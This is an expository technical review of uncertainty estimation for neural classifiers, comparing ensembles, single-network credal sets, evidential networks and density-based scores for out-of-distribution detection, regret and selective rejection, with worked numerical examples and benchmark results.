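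They suggest that the Wasserstein measure beats MI because it reflects how widely the predictions are spread. A two-class example shows how this could help. Suppose two members give the favoured class of an ID image probabilities of 0.999 and 0.9, and give one class of an OOD image probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. MI is wrongly higher for the ID image, at 0.033 nats, than for the OOD image, at 0.020 nats. The interval widths, 0.099 for the ID image and 0.2 for the OOD image, are in the right order. For many OOD images, the members disagree widely but none is confident, and MI gives this kind of disagreement little weight.

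The Hartley measure becomes impractical with many classes because it considers every subset of them. Ten classes have 1,024 subsets, but 100 classes have more than 10³⁰. Wang and colleagues did not test a total uncertainty score, so their comparison shows only that some epistemic scores detect out-of-distribution inputs better than MI does.

### Credal sets from one network

Training an ensemble to build a credal set takes a lot of compute. Hofman, Löhr and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration*, build the set from one trained network instead. Their method computes how far the network's probabilities can shift before they fit the training data too poorly to be plausible.

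1. Choose a class k and add the same number t to its logit for every training example. A positive t raises the probability of class k, and a negative t lowers it.
2. Compute the likelihood of the training labels after this change, as a fraction of the original likelihood.
3. Find the lowest and highest t for which this fraction stays above a chosen limit, such as 0.5.
4. For a new input, add each of these two values to the logit of class k. The resulting probabilities are the ends of the interval for that class.

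The first three steps happen only once per class. The method needs only the network's logits, so it works with large pre-trained models such as CLIP, which matches images with text, and TabPFN, which makes predictions from tables. Hofman, Löhr and colleagues describe its OOD detection as competitive with that of other credal methods, while requiring orders of magnitude less computation.

However, the intervals contain no more information about the input than the network's own probabilities do. If the network gives class k a probability of p, the shifted probability is

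p·eᵗ / (1 − p + p·eᵗ)

The credal set depends only on the class probabilities p and on t, which is the same for every input. An ambiguous digit and a shoe with the same class probabilities therefore get the same credal set, and no score computed from the set can separate them.

For a small shift of t in either direction, the width of the interval is about 2t · p(1 − p). If t is the same for every class, the widths add up to about 2t · (1 − Σₖ pₖ²), which is a constant times the total uncertainty under squared loss. A score based on the widths would therefore rank inputs almost exactly as a total uncertainty score from the same network does, even though the intervals are meant to measure epistemic uncertainty.

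The entropy difference behaves differently on these sets, but not necessarily better. Suppose there are two classes and t can vary between −0.5 and 0.5. If the network gives the first class a probability of 0.5, the interval runs from 0.378 to 0.622 and the entropy difference is 0.030 nats. If the probability is 0.99, the interval is narrower, from 0.984 to 0.994, but the entropy difference is higher, at 0.046 nats, so the score would flag the more confident prediction first.

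### Dirichlet outputs

An evidential network outputs an amount of evidence for each class instead of a single set of probabilities. Adding one to each amount gives the parameters α₁ to α_K of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over sets of class probabilities. The expected probability of class k is αₖ/S, where S is the sum of all the parameters. With more evidence, the distribution is more concentrated around these expected probabilities.

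The simplest epistemic score is K/S, which equals 1 when there is no evidence and approaches 0 as the evidence grows. MI also has an exact formula for a Dirichlet distribution, so both scores require only one pass through one network. The table shows what the scores would be for a ten-class digit classifier, with MI and total uncertainty in nats.

| Evidence | K/S | MI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
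| None | 1.00 | 0.374 | 2.303 |
| 10 for "7" | 0.50 | 0.190 | 1.677 |
| 90 for "7" | 0.10 | 0.038 | 0.500 |
| 45 for "1" and 45 for "7" | 0.10 | 0.039 | 1.083 |

Ideally, a shoe would produce no evidence, a clear 7 would produce a lot of evidence for one class, and an ambiguous stroke would produce a lot for two classes. Both epistemic scores would then be low for the stroke, but total uncertainty would be fairly high. In the first three rows, where at most one class has evidence, all three scores rank the images in the same order.

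The main criticism of evidential networks is that they can't learn from ordinary training data how much evidence to output. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier left them out of their 2025 experiments because several papers had argued that these networks don't represent epistemic uncertainty faithfully. One of those papers, by Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), is about trying to learn epistemic uncertainty by minimising a loss.

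A common training loss averages the log loss over the Dirichlet distribution that the network predicts. Suppose an image is equally likely to be a 1 or a 7, and these are the only classes. The expected loss is 1.000 with parameters (1, 1) and 0.719 with (10, 10), and it approaches 0.693 as the parameters grow. The expected probabilities are correct in every case, but larger parameters, which represent more evidence, always lower the loss, even if the network has trained on very few such images.

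Developers usually add a penalty to stop the evidence from growing without limit, so the amount of evidence the network outputs depends on the penalty's strength as well as the data. The loss on ID examples also doesn't require the evidence to be low for an OOD input such as a shoe.

Experiments also suggest that the two kinds of uncertainty are hard to separate in these networks. In 2024, Mucsányi and colleagues trained one standard version, EDL, on different shares of CIFAR-10. Its average aleatoric estimate fell from 1.70 with a tenth of the data to 0.72 with all of it, although the test images were no less ambiguous. The correlation between its aleatoric and epistemic estimates was 0.9993. With a correlation this high, their sum ranks images almost the same way as either estimate alone.

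EDL ranked eleventh of the 18 methods on corrupted ImageNet images, and PostNet, which derives its evidence from the density of the network's features, ranked thirteenth. Both did slightly better than an ordinary network on these images but worse on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. They were the two best methods at predicting which ImageNet photographs the classifier would get wrong, although their classification accuracy was lower. The benchmark considered total scores for both, but its ranking shows only each method's best score.

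Evidential networks also had weak OOD results in the 2026 *probly* benchmark, whose main results include only epistemic scores for this task.

A 2026 molecular study reports AUROC for both epistemic and total uncertainty, and the two differ by less than 0.01 on each dataset. Total uncertainty had the higher AUROC on BACE (0.452 vs. 0.445), while epistemic uncertainty had the higher AUROC on CDK2 (0.603 vs. 0.599).

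## What AUROC says about epistemic uncertainty

Researchers often treat a high OOD AUROC as evidence that a method estimates epistemic uncertainty well. For their single-network credal sets, Hofman and colleagues describe strong OOD detection as an indication of a good epistemic representation. A low AUROC can also count against a method. In the *probly* benchmark, Hofman and colleagues cite the poor results of evidential networks as further evidence that these networks don't represent epistemic uncertainty faithfully.

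Using AUROC to judge epistemic uncertainty estimates assumes that OOD inputs have high epistemic uncertainty, an assumption that *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction* (2025) describes as common. Even if the assumption is true, it implies only that a good epistemic estimate should have a high AUROC. A high AUROC can have other causes, such as the difference in style between MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs.

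### The best possible OOD score

Let p_id(x) and p_ood(x) be the densities of an input x under the ID and OOD distributions. The density ratio is p_ood(x)/p_id(x). Paplhám and colleagues use the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about statistical tests, to show that no score detects OOD inputs better than this ratio. The proof is short:

1. Let detector A flag every input whose density ratio is above a threshold τ. Let detector B be any other detector that flags at most the same share of ID inputs.
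2. For each detector, add up p_ood(x) − τ · p_id(x) over the inputs it flags. This quantity is positive exactly where the ratio is above τ, so A collects all the positive terms and no negative ones. B's sum can't be larger.
3. Each sum equals the detector's true-positive rate minus τ times its false-positive rate. Therefore TPR(A) − TPR(B) ≥ τ · (FPR(A) − FPR(B)) ≥ 0.

Detector A catches at least as many OOD inputs as B at every threshold, so the density ratio has the highest possible ROC curve and therefore the highest AUROC.

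The density ratio depends only on how the inputs are distributed, not on their labels. Shuffling all the training labels and retraining the ensemble would change its entropies and MI but leave the ratio the same. Replacing the OOD test set changes the ratio, but the ensemble still gives each image the same scores, so no one of those scores can be optimal for every OOD set.

In an invented example, two networks classify cats and dogs on a benchmark where blurred photographs count as OOD. The inputs are a sharp photograph of a rare hairless dog and a blurred photograph of an ordinary dog.

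| Image | ID density | OOD density | Density ratio | Probability of "dog" | MI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hairless dog, sharp | 0.002 | 0.0002 | 0.1 | 0.90 and 0.20 | 0.275 |
| Ordinary dog, blurred | 0.001 | 0.05 | 50 | 0.97 and 0.97 | 0 |

The density ratio ranks the blurred dog above the hairless one, and MI reverses the order. MI's order is the right one for an epistemic score, because the networks already recognise the blurred dog but still have something to learn about hairless dogs. AUROC nevertheless counts MI's order as an error.

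Paplhám and colleagues built a one-dimensional regression task in which they knew the true function, the noise and the density of the training inputs, so they could compute the best score for each purpose exactly. They used each score to select 20% of the inputs. The OOD score selected the region with little training data, while the best score for epistemic error selected places where the prediction was far from the true function. Of the inputs that either score selected, both selected at most 35%. The best score for avoiding large losses selected the noisy region, which overlapped with the OOD selection by at most 1%.

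### Which label, or which distribution?

Li and colleagues use this mismatch to argue against classifier-based detectors in general. For example, if a picture of an aeroplane happens to share features with cats, a classifier trained on cats and dogs may confidently label it "cat".

The classifier's uncertainty is about which of its labels fits the image, but OOD detection requires knowing whether the image came from another distribution. Li and colleagues call these label uncertainty and OOD uncertainty. An ID photograph with several correct labels has high label uncertainty, while the aeroplane can have low label uncertainty even though it is OOD.

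They demonstrated the second case with a small network trained to distinguish cars from trucks in CIFAR-10. Its confidence on pictures of dogs overlapped entirely with its confidence on trucks, so no confidence threshold could separate dogs from trucks.

The members of an ensemble may disagree about whether an aeroplane is a cat or a dog, but their disagreement is still about those two labels, not about whether the image is out-of-distribution (OOD). This disagreement also tends to shrink as in-distribution (ID) data accumulates, whereas the density ratio between the OOD and ID distributions does not.

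Li and colleagues add that good classification can conflict with detecting changes in appearance, because developers design networks to make the same prediction even when an object moves or the image becomes slightly noisy. On a benchmark that counts blurred images as OOD, a better classifier could therefore have a lower AUROC.

### How well the proxy works

One reply is that a score can rank inputs usefully even if it measures the wrong quantity. Networks are often more confident about images that resemble their training data, so uncertainty about the label can indicate that an image is unfamiliar. Published results support this. In Paplhám and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, the epistemic score of a five-network ensemble reached an AUROC of 0.902 on near-OOD images and 0.929 on far-OOD images. A detector with those results is useful, though not optimal.

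The proxy performs much worse on ImageNet photographs with several correct labels (AUROC about 0.6) and on striped textures (close to chance). Li and colleagues' results for entropy show that stronger networks help. The table gives FPR@95 with ImageNet as the positive class.

| Network | ImageNet-OOD | Textures |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 82.0% | 52.2% |
| ViT-G/14 DINOv2 | 45.0% | 33.2% |

The second network is much larger and was trained on internet-scale data, which may have included many of the supposedly new classes. It still accepted almost half of the ImageNet-OOD images.

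A stricter test compares uncertainty scores with how well the network's features can separate ID from OOD inputs. A logistic regression trained to separate ID features from OOD features estimates the log of their density ratio, up to a constant. Paplhám and colleagues trained one for APPA-REAL, the face photographs for which several people guessed each person's age, and it separated the photographs from near-OOD drawings, dolls and animals with an AUROC of 0.983. The epistemic scores of fourteen uncertainty methods, which all used the same features, reached only 0.480 to 0.675.

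The logistic regression had an advantage because it was trained on examples of the OOD images. It also relied partly on differences between the two image collections, since it could separate APPA-REAL faces from ordinary faces in the other collection with an AUROC of 0.936. Still, the gap is so large that the features must have contained a strong signal that the epistemic scores mostly did not reflect, so missing information in the features can't explain the low scores.

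The reply therefore justifies using epistemic scores as detectors on some datasets, but not using AUROC to judge epistemic estimates. Judging them by AUROC would require that methods with higher AUROCs also have better epistemic estimates, which researchers can test only with a separate measure of epistemic uncertainty.

### Regret and mutual information

Paplhám and colleagues use regret as that measure. Regret is the part of a model's expected loss that the best possible predictor would avoid. If the true label probabilities are p and the model predicts q, the regret under log loss is KL(p‖q). For example, if an image is a cat with probability 0.9 and the model predicts 0.55, the regret is 0.29 nats.

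For a Bayesian model, MI is the expected value of this regret. Each setting θ of the weights gives label probabilities p_θ, and the model predicts with their posterior average, q. If θ were correct, the regret would be KL(p_θ‖q). Averaging this over the posterior gives MI, by the same formula as for ensemble members.

MI is therefore the expected regret under the model's own posterior. The actual regret can be very different. If both members of a two-member ensemble predict (0.99, 0.01), MI is zero, but the regret is 4.50 nats if the true probabilities are (0.01, 0.99). MI equals the expected regret only under log loss and when the prediction averages over the posterior. A five-member ensemble only approximates that average, and the true probabilities may not match any setting of the network's weights.

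### Fourteen methods and fifty labels per image

Ordinary datasets have only one label per image, so the true label probabilities are unknown. CIFAR-10H provides about fifty human labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Paplhám and colleagues treated the distribution of these labels as the true probabilities and used it to compute each model's regret on each image.

They then tested how well each method's epistemic estimate identified the images with high regret. They removed images from most to least uncertain and measured the average regret of those that remained. They rescaled the area under the resulting curve so that 0 means a perfect order and 1 means a random one. The table shows seven of the fourteen methods, with each method's rank in brackets.

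| Method | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD AUROC | Regret area (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.902 (1) | 0.929 (2) | 0.478 (8) |
| DDU | 0.899 (2) | 0.935 (1) | 0.438 (5) |
| Evidential network | 0.861 (5) | 0.891 (6) | 0.153 (1) |
| PostNet | 0.837 (6) | 0.888 (7) | 0.576 (13) |
| SWAG | 0.822 (11) | 0.836 (12) | 0.246 (2) |
| SNGP | 0.816 (12) | 0.852 (11) | 0.370 (3) |
| NatPN | 0.256 (14) | 0.219 (14) | 1.858 (14) |

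SWAG averages over weights collected late in training, SNGP replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process, and NatPN is an evidential method based on feature density. SWAG and SNGP were among the three best methods at identifying regret but among the four worst at OOD detection.

Across all fourteen methods, the rank correlation between AUROC and regret was 0.18 for near-OOD images and 0.04 for far-OOD images. Even these low values depend on NatPN, which came last in every column. Without it, the published ranks give correlations of −0.03 and −0.20. A very low AUROC may therefore indicate a badly broken epistemic score, but among the other methods AUROC didn't predict how well a method identified regret.

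Randomness in training doesn't explain the disagreement. The regret rankings from different seeds had an average correlation of 0.93, and the near-OOD and far-OOD rankings had a correlation of 0.92.

Paplhám and colleagues repeated the comparison with fifteen methods on DCIC, a group of eight image datasets on subjects such as plankton and tree species. They left out three datasets because the regret rankings varied too much between seeds. On the other five, correlations with OOD detection ranged from −0.05 to 0.52, with a median of 0.21.

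Agreement was higher on APPA-REAL, with correlations of 0.64 for near-OOD images and 0.47 for far-OOD images. Those networks were trained on the full distribution of age guesses for each face. When they were trained on a single age per face, as most classifiers are trained on a single label, the correlations fell to 0.17 and 0.02.

The result also complicates the *probly* benchmark's conclusion about evidential networks. On CIFAR-10H, the evidential network was best at ordering images by log-loss regret, as measured by the rescaled area. But that area measures only the order. Before rescaling, the network's area was the worst of all because its predictions were so far from the human labels. Under squared loss, the network ranked thirteenth even after rescaling. Whether its epistemic estimate is good depends on which of these results matters to the user.

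### What the correlations can't settle

Fourteen methods are too few to estimate a correlation precisely. Any correlation below 0.53 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, including the far-OOD result on APPA-REAL. But a correlation of 0.18 doesn't prove that the two rankings are unrelated, because a standard approximation gives a 95% interval from about −0.4 to 0.65. The study is therefore stronger evidence against close agreement on CIFAR-10H than against a moderate relationship.

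Regret rankings also depend on the loss, so a researcher who rejects AUROC in favour of regret still has to choose one. On CIFAR-10H, the regret rankings under log, squared and zero-one loss had correlations of only 0.25 to 0.44 with one another. The near-OOD ranking had a higher correlation, 0.53, with the zero-one regret ranking.

The study also measured regret only on ID images, because an image from a new class has no correct probabilities over the old classes. It shows that AUROC is a weak indicator of whether an epistemic estimate finds errors on familiar kinds of images. Someone who wants epistemic uncertainty to mean unfamiliarity could reply that regret leaves out images from new classes, which matter most.

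Paplhám and colleagues acknowledge further limits. They take their ground truth from a sample of human opinions, which can differ from the real label probabilities. The regret they measure includes errors from an unsuitable network design or incomplete training, which more data might not fix. They used only one network design per dataset and only three seeds, or five on APPA-REAL.

Their results also show a weakness in the epistemic estimates themselves. On CIFAR-10H, under log loss, the aleatoric estimate ordered images by regret better than the epistemic estimate for thirteen of the fourteen methods. For the deep ensemble, the regret area was 0.478 with MI and 0.450 with either average member entropy or total uncertainty. This is probably because the networks made their largest errors on ambiguous images. True aleatoric uncertainty had a correlation of 0.87 with regret, so a good measure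 of ambiguity also identified high-regret images.

### Rejecting errors and OOD inputs together

Many users want to avoid acting on a wrong answer, whether the cause is a new class or a difficult image from a familiar one. They don't need to know whether the input is OOD. Paplhám and colleagues note that the optimal score changes when the task combines OOD detection with classification.

Suppose every wrong answer costs 1, and any answer is wrong for an image from a new class. The expected cost of accepting an input x is then:

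P(OOD | x) + P(ID | x) · P(error | x, ID)

The user should reject the inputs where this loss is highest. An invented example with two handwritten digits shows how this ranking can differ from an OOD detector's.

| Input | P(OOD) | P(error) if ID | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke that could be a 1 or a 7 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.525 |
| Clear 7 in an unusual style | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.314 |

A pure OOD detector should flag the unusual 7 before the ambiguous stroke, but a user who wants to avoid errors should reject the ambiguous stroke first. Flagging such strokes is therefore correct in the combined task, even though it is the main complaint about total uncertainty.

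Total uncertainty is also directly justified here, because P(error | x, ID) is the total uncertainty under zero-one loss. MI omits the errors that come from ambiguity.

If no inputs are OOD, only the error term remains. In that case, Hofman and colleagues prove that ordering inputs by expected loss gives the best average result over all rejection rates. The loss on an input that the model accepts at a low acceptance rate also counts at every higher rate, so the model should accept the inputs with the smallest expected losses first.

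Paplhám and colleagues extend this to users who want to limit both expected loss and regret. The best score is then

(1 − λ) · aleatoric + λ · epistemic

with λ between 1/2 and 1. At λ = 1/2, this ranks inputs by total uncertainty, and at λ = 1, by epistemic uncertainty alone. Aleatoric uncertainty never deserves more weight than epistemic uncertainty.

Suppose one image is equally likely to show a cat or a dog, and the model correctly predicts 50% for each. The aleatoric uncertainty is 0.69 nats and the regret is zero. A second image certainly shows a cat, but the model predicts "cat" with probability 0.55, so the aleatoric uncertainty is zero and the regret is 0.60 nats. A user who wants to avoid losses should reject the first image before the second, and one who wants to avoid regret should do the opposite.

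The theorem uses the true values, but current estimates benefit little from the extra flexibility. Paplhám and colleagues chose the best weights for each method using the test data. On all but one dataset, the weighted estimates were typically only 3% to 9% closer to the optimum than the method's best single estimate.

When the data include OOD inputs, total uncertainty captures the error term directly but is only a proxy for P(OOD | x). *Position* shows the effect of this gap in an experiment on mixed CIFAR-10 and SVHN images. A score that also used the true probability of each input did much better than MI, average member entropy or softmax confidence, though a real detector would not have that probability.

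### Adding the probability of the input

Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando propose in *Position* that models should estimate this missing quantity. They call it domain uncertainty and treat it as a third source alongside aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, which both take the input x as given. Domain uncertainty concerns whether x itself is plausible under the training data D. They combine it with the classifier's prediction:

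p(x, y | D) = p(x | D) · p(y | x, D)

A classifier might give a photograph of an aeroplane a 0.99 probability of being a cat. If the photograph has a very low density under a distribution of cat and dog photographs, multiplying the probability by the density gives a low score, which flags the photograph as out-of-distribution. Christopher Bishop suggested multiplying these two quantities in 1993.

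Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando discuss two difficulties. The density of images is hard to estimate, and deep generative models sometimes assign higher densities to OOD images than to ID images, which affects detection directly. The product also doesn't show whether a low value comes from an implausible input or an uncertain label, which matters mainly to a user who wants to know why the model is uncertain.

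Li and colleagues raise a more basic objection, which would apply even to a perfect density estimate. If a share s of all inputs is OOD and r(x) is the density ratio, Bayes' rule gives:

P(OOD | x) = s · r(x) / (s · r(x) + 1 − s)

This probability rises with the density ratio, which requires p_ood(x) as well as p_id(x). The ID density alone doesn't determine it.

In one example of the problem, ID inputs come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and OOD inputs from one with mean 2, both with variance 1. The ratio of OOD to ID density is then exp(2x − 2), so the larger x is, the more likely it is to be OOD.

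| x | ID density | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.004 | 0.0003 |
| 1 | 0.242 | 1 |

A detector that flags low ID density gives an input of −3 a much higher OOD score than an input of 1, but −3 is almost certainly an unusual ID input because OOD inputs hardly ever fall there. This detector has an AUROC of 0.855, compared with 0.921 for the density ratio.

Low density is the optimal score if OOD inputs are spread evenly over all possible inputs, because p_ood(x) is then constant. Density-based detectors such as DDU work best when OOD inputs are spread roughly evenly over the network's feature space. But whether inputs are spread evenly depends on how they are represented. Measuring pixel brightness on a different scale can change which images have the lowest density, but it multiplies both densities by the same factor for any given image, so their ratio stays the same.

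The level of detail the model captures also matters. Suppose the ID data contains 1,000 dog breeds and 10 cat breeds, with as many dogs as cats overall. A model that captures the frequency of each breed would give a typical dog a hundredth of the density of a typical cat. Dogs would then look more out-of-distribution than cats, which doesn't help someone who wants to detect other animals.

Li and colleagues also found that a better density model can be a worse OOD detector. They fitted Gaussians to a ResNet-50's features for ImageNet, then gradually replaced the estimated covariance with a generic one. The fit to ID images worsened, but AUROC on ImageNet-OOD steadily improved. In another test, a diffusion model trained on ImageNet failed badly at detecting Textures images. It could often reconstruct them accurately from noisy versions, even though it had never trained on them.

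Developers can estimate the density ratio more directly by training the classifier with an extra class for OOD examples, but those examples must resemble the OOD inputs that appear later. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class. It then detected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to the ID classes.
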